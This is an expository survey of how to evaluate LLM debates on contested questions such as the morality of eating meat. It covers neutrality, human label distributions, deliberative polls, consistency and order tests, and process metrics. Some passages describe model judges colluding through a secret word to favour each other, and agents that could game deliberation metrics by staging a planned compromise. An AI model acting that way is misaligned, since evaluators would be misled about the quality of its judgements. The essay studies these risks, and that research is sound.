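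This is good evidence that the models can read legal opinions, but it doesn't show that they reproduce the disagreement. On a question that splits people 70/30, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time, which is higher than the human figure because the model never gives the minority answer.

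### Answering, judging and debating

The fullest test of how models treat divisive questions is *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025). Its 905 questions come from ten datasets, and each has two defensible answers. They cover moral dilemmas, public policy, manners, taste, unsolved scientific problems and short stories in which the cause of an event is ambiguous. Where a dataset recorded people's answers, the researchers mostly kept questions on which no answer had more than 70% support.

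Five models took each of three roles:

- As *answerer*, the model replied to the question and could say that it was debatable or that both sides had merit.
- As *judge*, it assessed two answers of up to 100 words, one for each side, that another copy of the model had written. It either chose between them, with a tie allowed, or scored each separately.
- As *debater*, two copies argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or called a tie.

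In one example from Radharapu and colleagues, the question is whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The answerer replied that it depends on the person, the judge favored the large circle, and the judge of a debate favored the close friends.

The researchers counted an answer as neutral if it took no side, if the judge called a tie, or if the two scores were equal. The table gives each model's percentage of neutral results, averaged here over the ten datasets with equal weight.

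| Model | Answering | Scoring separately | Choosing between two | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 61 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 33 | 11 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 38 | under 1 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 29 | under 1 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 33 | 13 | 38 |

Models were neutral far less often as judges and in debates than when they answered alone. On policy questions from the website ProCon, GPT-4o was neutral 94% of the time when it answered alone, 18% when it chose between two answers and 28% after a debate. But Claude was just as neutral when it scored answers separately as when it answered alone, and Llama 3.1 8B was almost as neutral after debates.

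Radharapu and colleagues conclude that debate doesn't preserve neutrality. Their figures also fit a milder reading, because every model declared more ties after a debate than when it chose between two short answers. Asking a model to pick a winner may cause most of the loss of neutrality, and giving it both sides at length may reverse some of that loss. The two conditions used different prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

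The wording of the request also affects the answerer. When the researchers didn't offer GPT-4o a neutral option, the share of its answers that were neutral fell from 85% to 31% on questions with conflicting evidence online. Part of the neutrality in the first column therefore comes from offering that option.

Radharapu and colleagues paired different debater and judge models to see which role determined the result. The share of ties depended on the judge and hardly at all on the debaters. They infer that a judge's initial leaning persists whatever the debaters argue. In Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, changing the auditor also mattered more than changing the models that proposed evidence. But the share of ties measures only how often a judge picks a side, so two judges with the same share could still favor opposite sides.

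In moral dilemmas the models often favoured saving more lives, and on scientific questions with mixed results, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, they tended to say no. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a related difficulty for any judge model, which must settle on one reading of a contested criterion such as "harmful" before applying it.

### Is a neutral answer the right one?

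A judge can have a high neutral share without matching human opinion. The people whose answers are in the datasets had no neutral option, so each took a side, and their disagreement appears only in the totals. To compare the judges with these people, Radharapu and colleagues gave a side one point for each win and half a point for each tie, then divided by the number of rounds. A judge that always calls a tie therefore gets the same 50/50 score as one that backs each side half the time.

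On the questions with human data, the judges that scored answers separately had a lower Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human distribution than the judges that chose between two answers. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers had selected questions on which people split, and a decisive judge would be further from a split distribution.

A judge can also give a tie because it has nothing to assess. When GPT-4o scored the bare words "yes" and "no" as answers to the ProCon questions, it gave both the same score 95% of the time, almost always 1 out of 10. It counted as neutral because it rated both answers equally badly.

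Radharapu and colleagues have doubts about which questions deserve neutrality. One of their questions is whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and they acknowledge that people may disagree about whether it lacks a consensus answer. They add that developers may sometimes want a model to take a stand even though people or legal systems differ. Their example is drinking alcohol, which is legal in some countries and not in others, so a useful answer depends on where the user is. Questions that do deserve a neutral answer deserve it for different reasons. Nobody knows whether there are parallel universes, while the answer to the question about friends depends on the person asking.

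The five models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of roles on current ones. Newer studies test parts of it. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write text on 107 issues from the Swedish election, using prompts that took no side. A GPT model wrote mostly neutral text on 77 of them, Claude on 31 and DeepSeek on 11, so neutrality varies widely between developers even when the models have no judging role. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 took the same position as GPT-4o on every issue, and all the models changed position at least once when the researchers rephrased a question.

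Two legal studies suggest that newer models still give a narrower range of answers than people do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of them, which the paper attributes to a lack of variability in the models. Zheng and colleagues asked ten models to answer the central yes-or-no question in 110 Supreme Court cases, all with a dissent. When the models had no information about the judge whose answer they had to predict, they gave the Court's answer 91% of the time. Their answers therefore reflected little of the justices' disagreement, though the models may have remembered the rulings and had no way to say that a question was open.

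### Opinion, population and prejudice

A human label distribution shows what people think, not what is correct, so it is an unsuitable reference for the mask statement. If 40% of the public wrongly rejected a true claim, a debate that convinced every judge of the truth would score worse than one that left 40% of them mistaken. Plank's argument for keeping variation doesn't cover such errors, so an evaluator should use the distribution only where the remaining disagreement is plausibly not a mistake.

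The complaint is weaker for the meat statement, because no better answer key is available. The evaluator only has to call a good score "representative" rather than "accurate".

Using human disagreement as the reference also requires choosing which population the annotators should represent. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes collecting several labels as a way to sample the opinions in a population, and a sample is informative only about the population it came from. Plank notes that annotators' backgrounds influence their labels, and *Knowing When to Escalate* cites evidence that changing the annotators can alter a noticeable share of results.

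Pooling ratings can hide disagreement between groups. If 90% of one group and 10% of an equally large group think eating meat is wrong, the pooled reference is 50/50, and a debate that ends in a 50/50 split gets a perfect score. Its divergence from either group's distribution is about 0.15, nearly as high as that of a one-sided verdict from a 70/30 split. Publishing the distribution for each group avoids this, though someone still has to decide which groups count and how much weight each gets.

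Language models can't yet stand in for these groups. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave GPT-6 Sol the profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans and compared its answers to eight policy questions with national surveys. The simulated shares differed from the survey shares by about 30 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another group did, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 and in the opposite direction in 51.

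The most serious objection is that using a distribution of human opinion as the reference can make prejudice part of the target. If a quarter of respondents think that women make worse surgeons, debate scores best when it reaches that verdict a quarter of the time. A majority label has the same problem, since it treats the majority's prejudices as correct and leaves out the people who disagree. The objection does limit how the score should be used, because a quarter of people believing something doesn't imply that it has a one-in-four chance of being right. An evaluator can ask debaters to estimate how many people hold a view and still require them to be factually accurate and consistent. Where there is a strong reason to reject a view, as with discrimination by name in hiring, it makes more sense to measure whether debate reduces the prejudice than whether it reproduces it.

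### Opinion after deliberation

Debate is supposed to change minds, which is a problem if the reference is a survey of people who haven't heard the arguments. If a debate uncovers a strong new consideration, its outcome should move away from existing opinion, but this would lower its score. People's opinions after hearing both sides may therefore be a better reference.

*Deliberative polling* measures this with real people. Researchers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The opinions in the second survey are more considered than those in the first, though still well short of what ideal reflection would produce.

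In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues report that, among those who chose a side, 57.0% were in favour before the panel received any information, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. The divergence between the first and last results is about 0.0004, so a debate would score almost the same against either.

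These net figures don't show how many people changed their minds, because they leave out undecided people and because the committee didn't release individual answers from the later surveys.

America in One Room, a deliberative poll of 526 registered voters in 2019, also produced a small average shift on one sensitive subject, hostility toward supporters of the opposing party. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) examines the poll's questions about these supporters, such as whether they "don't know enough". Hostility fell by an average of 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

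These polls are expensive, so researchers have tried to simulate them. Wali and Tayyab gave models the participants' demographic profiles and balanced briefings, and measured the same change in hostility:

| Respondents | Average change |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

None of the models matched people, and GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people also talked to one another and to experts, while the models only read. When the researchers replaced the briefings with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini both changed by −0.75, more than three times the human shift. Wali and Tayyab take this as evidence that political content triggers GPT-5.1's hostility. It also means that a before-and-after difference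 can't be read directly as a response to the arguments, since much of it occurs without them.

Letting the agents talk doesn't solve the problem. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from records of real respondents to the Korean poll's first survey and had them debate the reactors in groups of six. With all six models tested, a majority of the agents ended up in favour of halting construction, although the real panel had favoured resuming it. The results changed by at most 9 percentage points when the agents spoke without seeing what anyone else had said. Agents were also less likely to accept an argument when the researchers attributed it to another participant than when they gave no source. The simulated session was much more limited than the real panel's three days with experts and moderators, but a longer one wouldn't obviously help when the agents influence each other so little.

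The reference after deliberation therefore has to come from people. *DEBATE* (2025) is a cheaper source than a full poll. This benchmark records the private opinions of 2,788 people before and after they talked in groups of four. The discussions are short and have no expert briefing, so they show how people influence one another more than what people would think once well informed. Agents without extra training on these conversations agreed with each other too quickly.

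The way a deliberation is run also influences the opinions it produces. Someone has to write the briefing and choose the experts, and a booklet on meat that opens with photographs of slaughterhouses may lead to a different result from one that opens with farmers' livelihoods. Participants may also move towards the views of the most confident speaker. An evaluator can test for the briefing's influence by giving separate panels briefings from different authors. If the panels reach very different conclusions, the reference depends on the briefing as well as on the participants' values.

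Where a deliberative poll exists, it is best to score a debate against both the survey taken before deliberation and the one taken after. Suppose 30% of a panel thinks eating meat is wrong in the first survey and 40% in the second, and repeated model debates end in "wrong" 45% of the time. The divergence is 0.017 from the first survey and 0.002 from the second. An evaluator with only the first survey would conclude that the debate had drifted from public opinion, and would miss that it had moved in the same direction as people who took time to think. An evaluator with only the second would also need the pre-debate baseline to tell whether the debate had moved at all.

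## Evaluating a debate without a reference answer

Many contested statements have no reference rating, and collecting one from a deliberative poll costs too much. An evaluator can still catch some mistakes by looking for contradictions in a system's verdicts. If a system concludes both that eating meat is wrong and that it isn't, at least one of those verdicts must be mistaken.

### What economists do when there is no price

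Economists have the same problem when they try to value a clean river. It has no market price, so they use *stated-preference* surveys, which ask people whether they would support a policy at a given cost to themselves. Over several decades, economists have developed ways to judge whether the answers are credible without knowing the true value. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) proposes applying the same framework to language models.

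*Content validity* means that the survey clearly describes the good, the payment and the decision. *Construct validity* means that answers vary as theory predicts (theoretical validity) and that different measures of the same thing agree (convergent validity). *Criterion validity* means that answers match something closer to the truth, such as what people pay with real money. Economists also check reliability, whether the format rewards honest answers, and whether respondents believe the survey matters.

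Applied to a debate about "It is wrong to eat meat", these become fairly concrete questions:

| Concept | Question about the debate |
|---|---|
| Content validity | Do the debaters discuss eating meat, or only factory farms? |
| Theoretical validity | Does the verdict respond to how much the animals suffer? |
| Convergent validity | Do a verdict, a five-point rating and a written answer agree? |
| Criterion validity | Does a model that calls meat wrong avoid it when planning meals? |
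| Reliability | Does a second run reach the same verdict? |
| Incentive compatibility | Do the rules reward sound arguments or flattery of the judge? |
| Consequentiality | Does the verdict change if a canteen is going to act on it? |

The meal-planning test is the hardest to interpret. A model might include meat because the user asked for it, which doesn't contradict its verdict.

### Six models vote on clean water

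Alexander and Kling tried the framework on six models, using a published survey about water quality in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. They told each model that it was advising a four-person household and asked it to vote yes or no on a policy that would tax the household a set amount every year for five years. They varied the tax from $20 to $3,000, along with the household's income, the improvement in water quality and the area covered, and asked each version of the question ten times. They defined a model's *willingness to pay* as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes.

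The tests are stricter for an adviser. An adviser who recommends paying less for a larger improvement has made a mistake, even though a person who would do so themselves may just be careless.

The most basic prediction is that a higher tax will get fewer yes votes. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. At that price, GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time, while the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, voted yes 0% and 8% of the time.

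A policy that covers a whole region, including the household's own watershed, should also be worth at least as much as one that covers the watershed alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o broke this rule in five of eight comparisons. In one of them, Sonnet 4.5 valued the regional policy at $919 and the watershed policy at $1,620. Haiku could hardly fail this test because it voted yes at every price, so its votes don't show the most it would pay.

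The newest models passed every theoretical test that Alexander and Kling could score. They did less well on convergent validity, where Sonnet 5's valuations at an income of $75,000 averaged about four times the human figures and Terra's about six times. Haiku's answers were also inconsistent with each other. When asked to name a maximum tax, it gave medians between $575 and $1,650, although it had voted for a $3,000 tax when advising a poorer household.

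Alexander and Kling acknowledge that they always listed "No" before "Yes". A bias towards one word or position could have produced the flat results, so the layout of the question might partly explain why a model's answers seem unaffected by price.

### Opposite statements, opposite verdicts

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) explains the general logic of such tests. The evaluator finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the system's answers are related in that way. If they aren't, at least one of them is wrong.

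Suppose a system debates 100 statements and their negations, and in 20 pairs it accepts both or rejects both. If every statement is either true or false, exactly one verdict in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong. The verdicts in the other 80 pairs could all be right or all be wrong.

For probabilities, the size of the contradiction is:

violation = |p(statement) + p(negation) − 1|

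If a system gives a probability of 0.7 to "It is wrong to eat meat" and 0.5 to "It is not wrong to eat meat", the violation is 0.2, the amount by which their sum differs from 1. This measure equals zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent, as *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) requires of such measures.

The argument from truth assumes that there is a true answer, and philosophers dispute whether the meat statement has one. But even if there are no moral truths, a judge who accepts both sentences hasn't given a usable verdict. The second sentence must negate the first. A judge can reject both "It is wrong to eat meat" and "It is good to eat meat" without contradiction, because eating meat might be neither.

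A negation test can give misleading results even when it is done correctly. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten recent models 20 moral dilemmas and asked whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. On Huang's scale, −1 means always answering "no", 1 means always answering "yes", and a consistent model scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off scored −0.91. By also varying the order of the options, Huang attributed −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to the option's position.

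GPT-5.6-Luna scored −0.08 without reasoning, which looks almost perfect. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model favoured the answer that affirmed the question by 0.42 on the same scale. In an ordinary yes-or-no question, a bias towards the word "no" can cancel a bias towards affirming, so the test detects neither.

There is no standard correction for this. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the form of a question significantly changed models' answers, but not consistently towards agreement. Huang addresses this by letting the model state its decision in its own words and having a second model record which course it chose. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the subjects' ratings on graded scales. A debate's judge could likewise write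 a short decision about meat for another model to classify.

The choice of statements also affects the result of the negation test. Huang found that these biases nearly vanished on dilemmas where a model strongly favored one side and were largest where it was almost evenly split, so a system that passes the test on easy questions may fail it on contested ones.

### Swapping the sides

A judge's verdict shouldn't depend on who speaks first, but GPT-4o's did when it judged climate claims for Rahman and colleagues. The evaluator can check for this by repeating each debate with the order reversed. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, varied the order of the arguments when they tested models as judges on 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, so there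 was no uncontroversial right answer, but the test works without one because a verdict that changes with the order alone is unreliable whichever party should have won.

Presentation order also affects people's choices, according to research cited in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own experiment, 369 people each judged one debate between models about who was guilty in a detective story. The speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so this wasn't a swap test. If the first speaker won more often, the cause could be the order or the strength of that side's case.

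An evaluator can't swap sides in a consensus debate, which has none, but can change the speaking order if the agents take turns. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) combined one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one. On questions where the two models began with different answers and the debate adopted one of them, the stronger model's answer prevailed 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Accuracy over all questions fell from 68.8% to 66.4% when the stronger model spoke last instead of first. Without an answer key, an evaluator would see the change in influence but not the small loss of accuracy.

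Some effects of speaking order fade during a debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for three agents on subjects such as abortion and gun violence. Whoever spoke first shifted attitudes early on, but final attitudes tended to be the same regardless of order. The test should therefore compare final outcomes.

It is best to combine the swap with the negation, because either test alone can point to the wrong cause. In this made-up example, a system holds 40 debates in each of four versions, and the table gives the share that end in "agree":

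| Statement | Critic of meat speaks first | Defender of meat speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| "It is wrong to eat meat" | 70% | 40% |
| "It is not wrong to eat meat" | 35% | 65% |

The full table shows that the judge favours the first speaker. When the critic of meat speaks first, 70% of debates on one wording and 65% on the other end against meat. When the defender speaks first, the figures are 40% and 35%. Averaged over both orders, the judge is close to evenly divided. An evaluator who always let the statement's supporter speak first would see the supporter win 70% of debates on the first wording, which opposes meat, and 65% on the second, which defends it, and would wrongly conclude that the judge tends to agree with the statement.

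### Reruns, paraphrases and reasons that ought to matter

Repeating a debate shows how much its verdict varies by chance. Suppose 20 debates on "It is wrong to eat meat" end in "agree" 60% of the time, and 20 on the paraphrase "Eating meat is morally wrong" do so 70%. With so few debates, a 10-point gap is common by chance, so it is no evidence that the wording mattered. The paraphrase also has to keep the meaning. A judge may reasonably treat "People should eat less meat" differently because it is a different claim.

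Variation between runs isn't always a fault. An evaluator who wants the verdicts to reflect a divided public would welcome a 60/40 split across runs, provided it doesn't come from something arbitrary such as the speaking order.

A judge that ignored the debaters and always answered "wrong" would pass the swap, rerun and paraphrase tests. The negation test would catch the judge if it repeated "wrong" mechanically, but not if it held a fixed opinion. Suttle and Lillis argue that a good judge must be open to persuasion, but not so open that the more skilful advocate always wins. The evaluator therefore also needs tests in which the verdict should change.

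For the meat statement, the evaluator could describe two farms that are identical except that workers at the second often break the hens' legs when loading them onto lorries. The share of "wrong" verdicts shouldn't be lower for the second farm, because everything bad about the first is also true of it. The share should probably fall if the person eating the chicken would become seriously ill without meat, and it should also fall if the meat was grown from cells and no bird died. A judge that still answers "wrong" every time is behaving like Haiku when it voted for a $3,000 tax.

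These predictions are less secure than the economists' because they rely on moral assumptions. Someone who objects to killing animals for food, however well the farmer treats them, has a reason to condemn both farms equally. The farm comparison should therefore count a change in the wrong direction as a failure, but not a lack of change. Someone who thinks harm to animals never matters would reject even this test.

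It is easier to agree on what shouldn't affect a verdict than on which verdict is right. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to exploit biases, for example by adding jargon or logical fallacies, without changing the facts of the story. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

### Scoring the discussion

The tests so far compare outcomes. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) instead score what happens between the first round and the last. Their standards come from theories of democratic deliberation, which hold that participants should answer each other's reasons, remain open to changing their minds and have a fair share of influence.

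Each agent states its position in every round, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate language model reads each message in context and gives its reasoning a quality score, q, from 0 to 1. For A agents over T rounds:

engagement = Σ q × |position now − position in the previous round| / (A × (T − 1))

The sum covers every agent in every round after the first. Engagement is high when agents change their positions a lot and justify the changes well.

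*Responsiveness* measures whether an agent has moved closer to the other agents' average position from the previous round. Each such move counts in proportion to q.

To measure *influence asymmetry*, Pitre and colleagues first credit an agent whenever another agent moves closer to its previous position:

influence of an agent = Σ q × (1 if another agent moved closer to it, otherwise 0)

The q here belongs to the agent that moved. Dividing each agent's influence by the total gives its share, p, and then:

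influence asymmetry = 1 − (−Σ p log p) / log A

The result is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if one agent has all of it.

*Balance* is meant to reward gradual agreement. It uses the standard deviation of the positions, which measures how spread out they are:

balance = (1 − largest fall in one round / total fall) × (1 − V / (T − 2))

V counts how often the spread switches between narrowing and widening. A very small constant added to the total fall prevents division by zero.

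Suppose three agents debate the meat statement for three rounds and every message has a q of 0.8:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The agents make four one-point moves, so engagement is 4 × 0.8 / 6, or 0.53. Three of the moves bring an agent closer to the others' average, so responsiveness is 0.40 if it is averaged over the same six opportunities. Agents 1 and 2 each get three credits for influence and Agent 3 gets one, which gives an asymmetry of 0.09. The standard deviation falls from 1.63 to 0.82 and then to 0.47. About 70% of the fall happens in the first round, so balance is 0.30.

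These measures can give odd results. In the example, Agent 2's move from 0 to 1 doesn't count as responsive, even if Agent 1 had just persuaded it, because the other two agents' average was 0. Agent 2 also gets as much credit for influence as Agent 1, mostly because it started in the middle and the others moved inwards. If no agent moves, the spread never falls and the formula gives a perfect balance of 1, but engagement is 0, so the measures have to be read together.

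### Breaking debates on purpose

Pitre and colleagues tested whether the measures detect what they should by telling GPT-4o agents to misbehave in particular ways during political debates. The table shows how far each score fell, as a share of its normal value. "Equality" is influence asymmetry reversed, so higher is better.

| Instruction to the agents | Engagement | Responsiveness | Equality | Balance |
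|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never change position | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Ignore one another | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Agree without evidence | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Let one agent dominate | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Keep switching positions | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Agree too early | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Each measure fell most when the agents broke the rule it was designed to monitor. This is reassuring but not very surprising. Engagement, for example, is calculated from changes in position, so it has to fall when agents stop changing position. The experiment shows that the measures detect obvious failures, but real debates may fail in subtler ways.

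The agents that kept switching are the most informative case. They presumably changed position more than usual, which by itself would raise engagement, yet engagement fell by 58%, so their quality scores must have dropped sharply. The results therefore depend heavily on the model that assigns those scores. If it scores fluent writing as good reasoning, the error affects every measure except balance.

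### Do people prefer the same debates?

Pitre and colleagues then compared the measures with people's judgements of debates that had no correct answer. Some debates were about city planning, with agents based on interviews with officials, businesses and others in Miami. In the rest, agents posed as politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Tim Scott and discussed statements like those in an online political quiz. Each subject had 60 pairs of debates, and three people read each pair and chose the debate with better deliberation. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73.

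The middle columns show how often each signal favoured the debate that most raters preferred, where guessing would score 0.50. The last column gives each signal's correlation with a correct final answer in a separate test of 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a demanding knowledge test. The ranges cover three models and a mixed team.

| Signal | City planning | Politics | Correct answers |
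|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 0.49–0.53 | 0.48–0.52 | 0.10–0.13 |
| Consensus | 0.53–0.57 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.17–0.20 |
| Overall score from a model judge | 0.58–0.63 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.35–0.39 |
| Four process measures combined | 0.72–0.75 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.52–0.57 |

Whether the agents reached consensus barely predicted which debate people preferred (0.51 to 0.57). The combined process measures predicted it much better (0.70 to 0.75).

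Part of this agreement comes from the instructions, which told raters to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence. The first three are close to the names of the measures. The result shows that the formulas capture roughly what people mean by these words, which is useful because formulas are cheaper than raters. It doesn't show that people would have chosen these qualities unprompted. The sample is also small. With 60 pairs, the gap between 0.75 and 0.63 is about seven debates.

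The MMLU-Pro questions provide better evidence that the process matters, since they have correct answers. When most agents began with a wrong answer, debates with high process scores ended with the right one 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores.

But agents that begin wrong can become right only by changing their answers, and changing answers raises engagement. If no agent changed its answer, such a debate would almost by definition score low and end wrong. To distinguish good deliberation from simple changes of answer, one would also need to compare how often high-scoring and low-scoring debates abandoned a correct majority. The model that scored the reasoning may also have been able to answer some of the questions itself and given higher scores to arguments for the correct answers. Pitre and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off or fell when some of the measures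 were very high.

### Letting models judge one another

Another substitute for an answer key is to pool the judgements of many models. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) does this to measure traits such as kindness. Models respond to everyday questions from Reddit, and other models compare pairs of responses against a written list of criteria, without being told which model wrote which response. They compare each pair in both orders, and if the preferred response changes with the order, the result counts as a tie.

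From these comparisons Chang and colleagues estimate how much each judge trusts each model, which is roughly how often the judge would pick that model's response as the best. They then give more weight to judges that score well themselves:

score of a model = Σ (score of each judge × that judge's trust in the model)

The scores appear on both sides, so the calculation starts with equal weights and repeats until they stop changing. Here is an invented case with three models:

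| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Plain average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Weighted score | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

C comes first, although both other models rank it last, because it strongly favours its own responses. The weighting then increases its lead. Hiding which model wrote each response makes this favouritism less likely, but models might still recognise their own style. Chang and colleagues tested deliberate favouritism by having some agents put a secret word in their responses and favour any response containing it. These agents' scores rose quickly as their number grew, while the other agents' scores stayed roughly the same relative to one another.

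The weighting assumes that a kinder model is a better judge of kindness. Chang and colleagues think this is probably true of kindness but may not be of plain speaking. For a debate about meat, the equivalent assumption would be that models with better moral views are better judges of moral arguments. Applying it would require a way to tell which moral views are better.

To check the method against people, seven raters, including some of the paper's authors, made the same kind of comparisons. The average distance between two people's trust scores was 0.3133, compared with 0.3130 between a person and a model. The first average includes each person's zero distance from themselves. Without those zeros it rises to about 0.37, so the models were closer to people, on average, than people were to each other. This may be because each person judged only about 50 scenarios, which makes individual scores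 noisy.

When 15 models judged one another's answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 possible pairs of models in the right order. This is an impressive result for a method that doesn't use the answer key. But better models tend to agree on science questions because they have found the same correct answer, while on value questions, such as those about kindness or eating meat, they may agree because they share training text and the mistakes that come with it.

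### From a good process to a good answer

A debate that passes all these tests had a consistent verdict, agents that took account of each other's arguments, and no dominant agent. To conclude that its answer is probably right, we must also assume that debates with these qualities usually reach good answers.

The water-quality survey shows why consistency can't establish that premise. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra both passed the theoretical tests of consistency. For one improvement to the local watershed, their estimated willingness to pay at an income of $75,000 was $1,155 and $1,623, respectively. If the tax were $1,400, Claude Sonnet 5 would usually recommend voting no and GPT-5.6 Terra would usually recommend voting yes. If there is a right recommendation, one of them is wrong, and the consistency tests don't show which.

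A moral view can be coherent and still be bad. A judge that gave no weight to animal pain could still return opposite verdicts for opposite statements and reach the same conclusion in every run, regardless of speaking order. Only the comparison between the two farms might reveal the problem, and only to an evaluator who had already decided that animal pain matters.

Fairness between participants doesn't guarantee a good answer either. For some decisions a fair procedure is enough, as when two people toss a coin to decide who goes first. But agents representing a farmer, a butcher and a diner could have equal influence in a debate about meat while no agent represented the animals. Influence asymmetry measures equality only among the agents that someone chose to include.

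The premise is more plausible if the right answer is whatever people would accept after ideal reflection, because a good debate resembles that kind of reflection. But the resemblance is distant when a few models exchange messages for five rounds.

A poor process is also weaker evidence of a bad answer than it seems. Domination by one agent is harmful only if that agent is wrong or the others had something to add, although Pitre and colleagues write that a flawed process makes any outcome unreliable. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, putting the stronger model first made influence less equal and accuracy slightly higher. Increasing the stronger model's influence further didn't always help. When it spoke last, telling it to be less agreeable raised its influence to 68.4% and accuracy to 68.1%. Telling the weaker models to be more agreeable as well raised its influence to 71.4%, but accuracy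 fell to 67.2%. Pitre and colleagues describe their measures as "diagnostic tools, not guarantees" and limit their standard to debates in which every participant should have an equal say.

The measures would probably become less informative if developers trained agents to score well on them. Agents could learn to start far apart, take turns conceding a point and meet in the middle in the last round. If the scoring model rated their explanations highly, the debate would score high on engagement, responsiveness and balance, even if the agents had planned the compromise from the start.

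## Measuring persuasion and telling it apart from truth

A debate can score well on every process measure because its debaters are persuasive, but they may be just as persuasive when they are wrong. Persuasion is also the easiest thing to measure when a question has no answer key, since the evaluator only has to record which side the audience takes.

Suppose debaters A and B face the same opponents, and each defends the right answer in half of its debates and the wrong answer in the other half:

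| | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Average win rate | Advantage of truth | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 60% | 72.5% | 25 points | 62.5% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10 points | 55% |

The *advantage of truth* is a debater's win rate when it is right minus its win rate when it is wrong. Debater B is more persuasive than debater A whether it is right or wrong, but has a smaller advantage of truth.

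The last column follows from the first two. When A is right, the judge is right 85% of the time. When A is wrong, the judge is right only if A loses, which happens 40% of the time. The average is 62.5%. In general:

judge's accuracy = 50% + half the advantage of truth

The judge therefore does better in the less persuasive debater's debates. An evaluator without an answer key would see only the average win rates and probably prefer B.

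### What each measure records

A win rate depends on the opponents, so a debater can raise its own by facing weak ones. *Elo ratings*, which come from chess, correct for this by putting all the debaters on one scale. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, then:

chance that debater 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) / 400))

A lead of 400 Elo points means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A leads its opponents by 301 points when it is right and by 70 when it is wrong, a difference of 231. For B the leads are 382 and 241, a difference of 141. Here, being right helps B less than it helps A by both Elo rating and win rate.

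Percentage-point gaps and Elo gaps can rank debaters differently. A debater that won 99% of the time when right and 90% when wrong would gain only 9 percentage points from being right, less than B, but about 417 Elo points, more than A. The judge's accuracy depends on the percentages, so an evaluator who cares about accuracy should report those too.

Neither measure shows how far anyone's opinion moved. Researchers measure this *attitude shift* by asking people to rate a statement before and after an argument and comparing them with a control group that heard no argument. The shift can be large without changing anyone's verdict. A person who moves from 10 to 40 on a 100-point scale still disagrees with the statement, while one who moves from 45 to 55 has changed sides.

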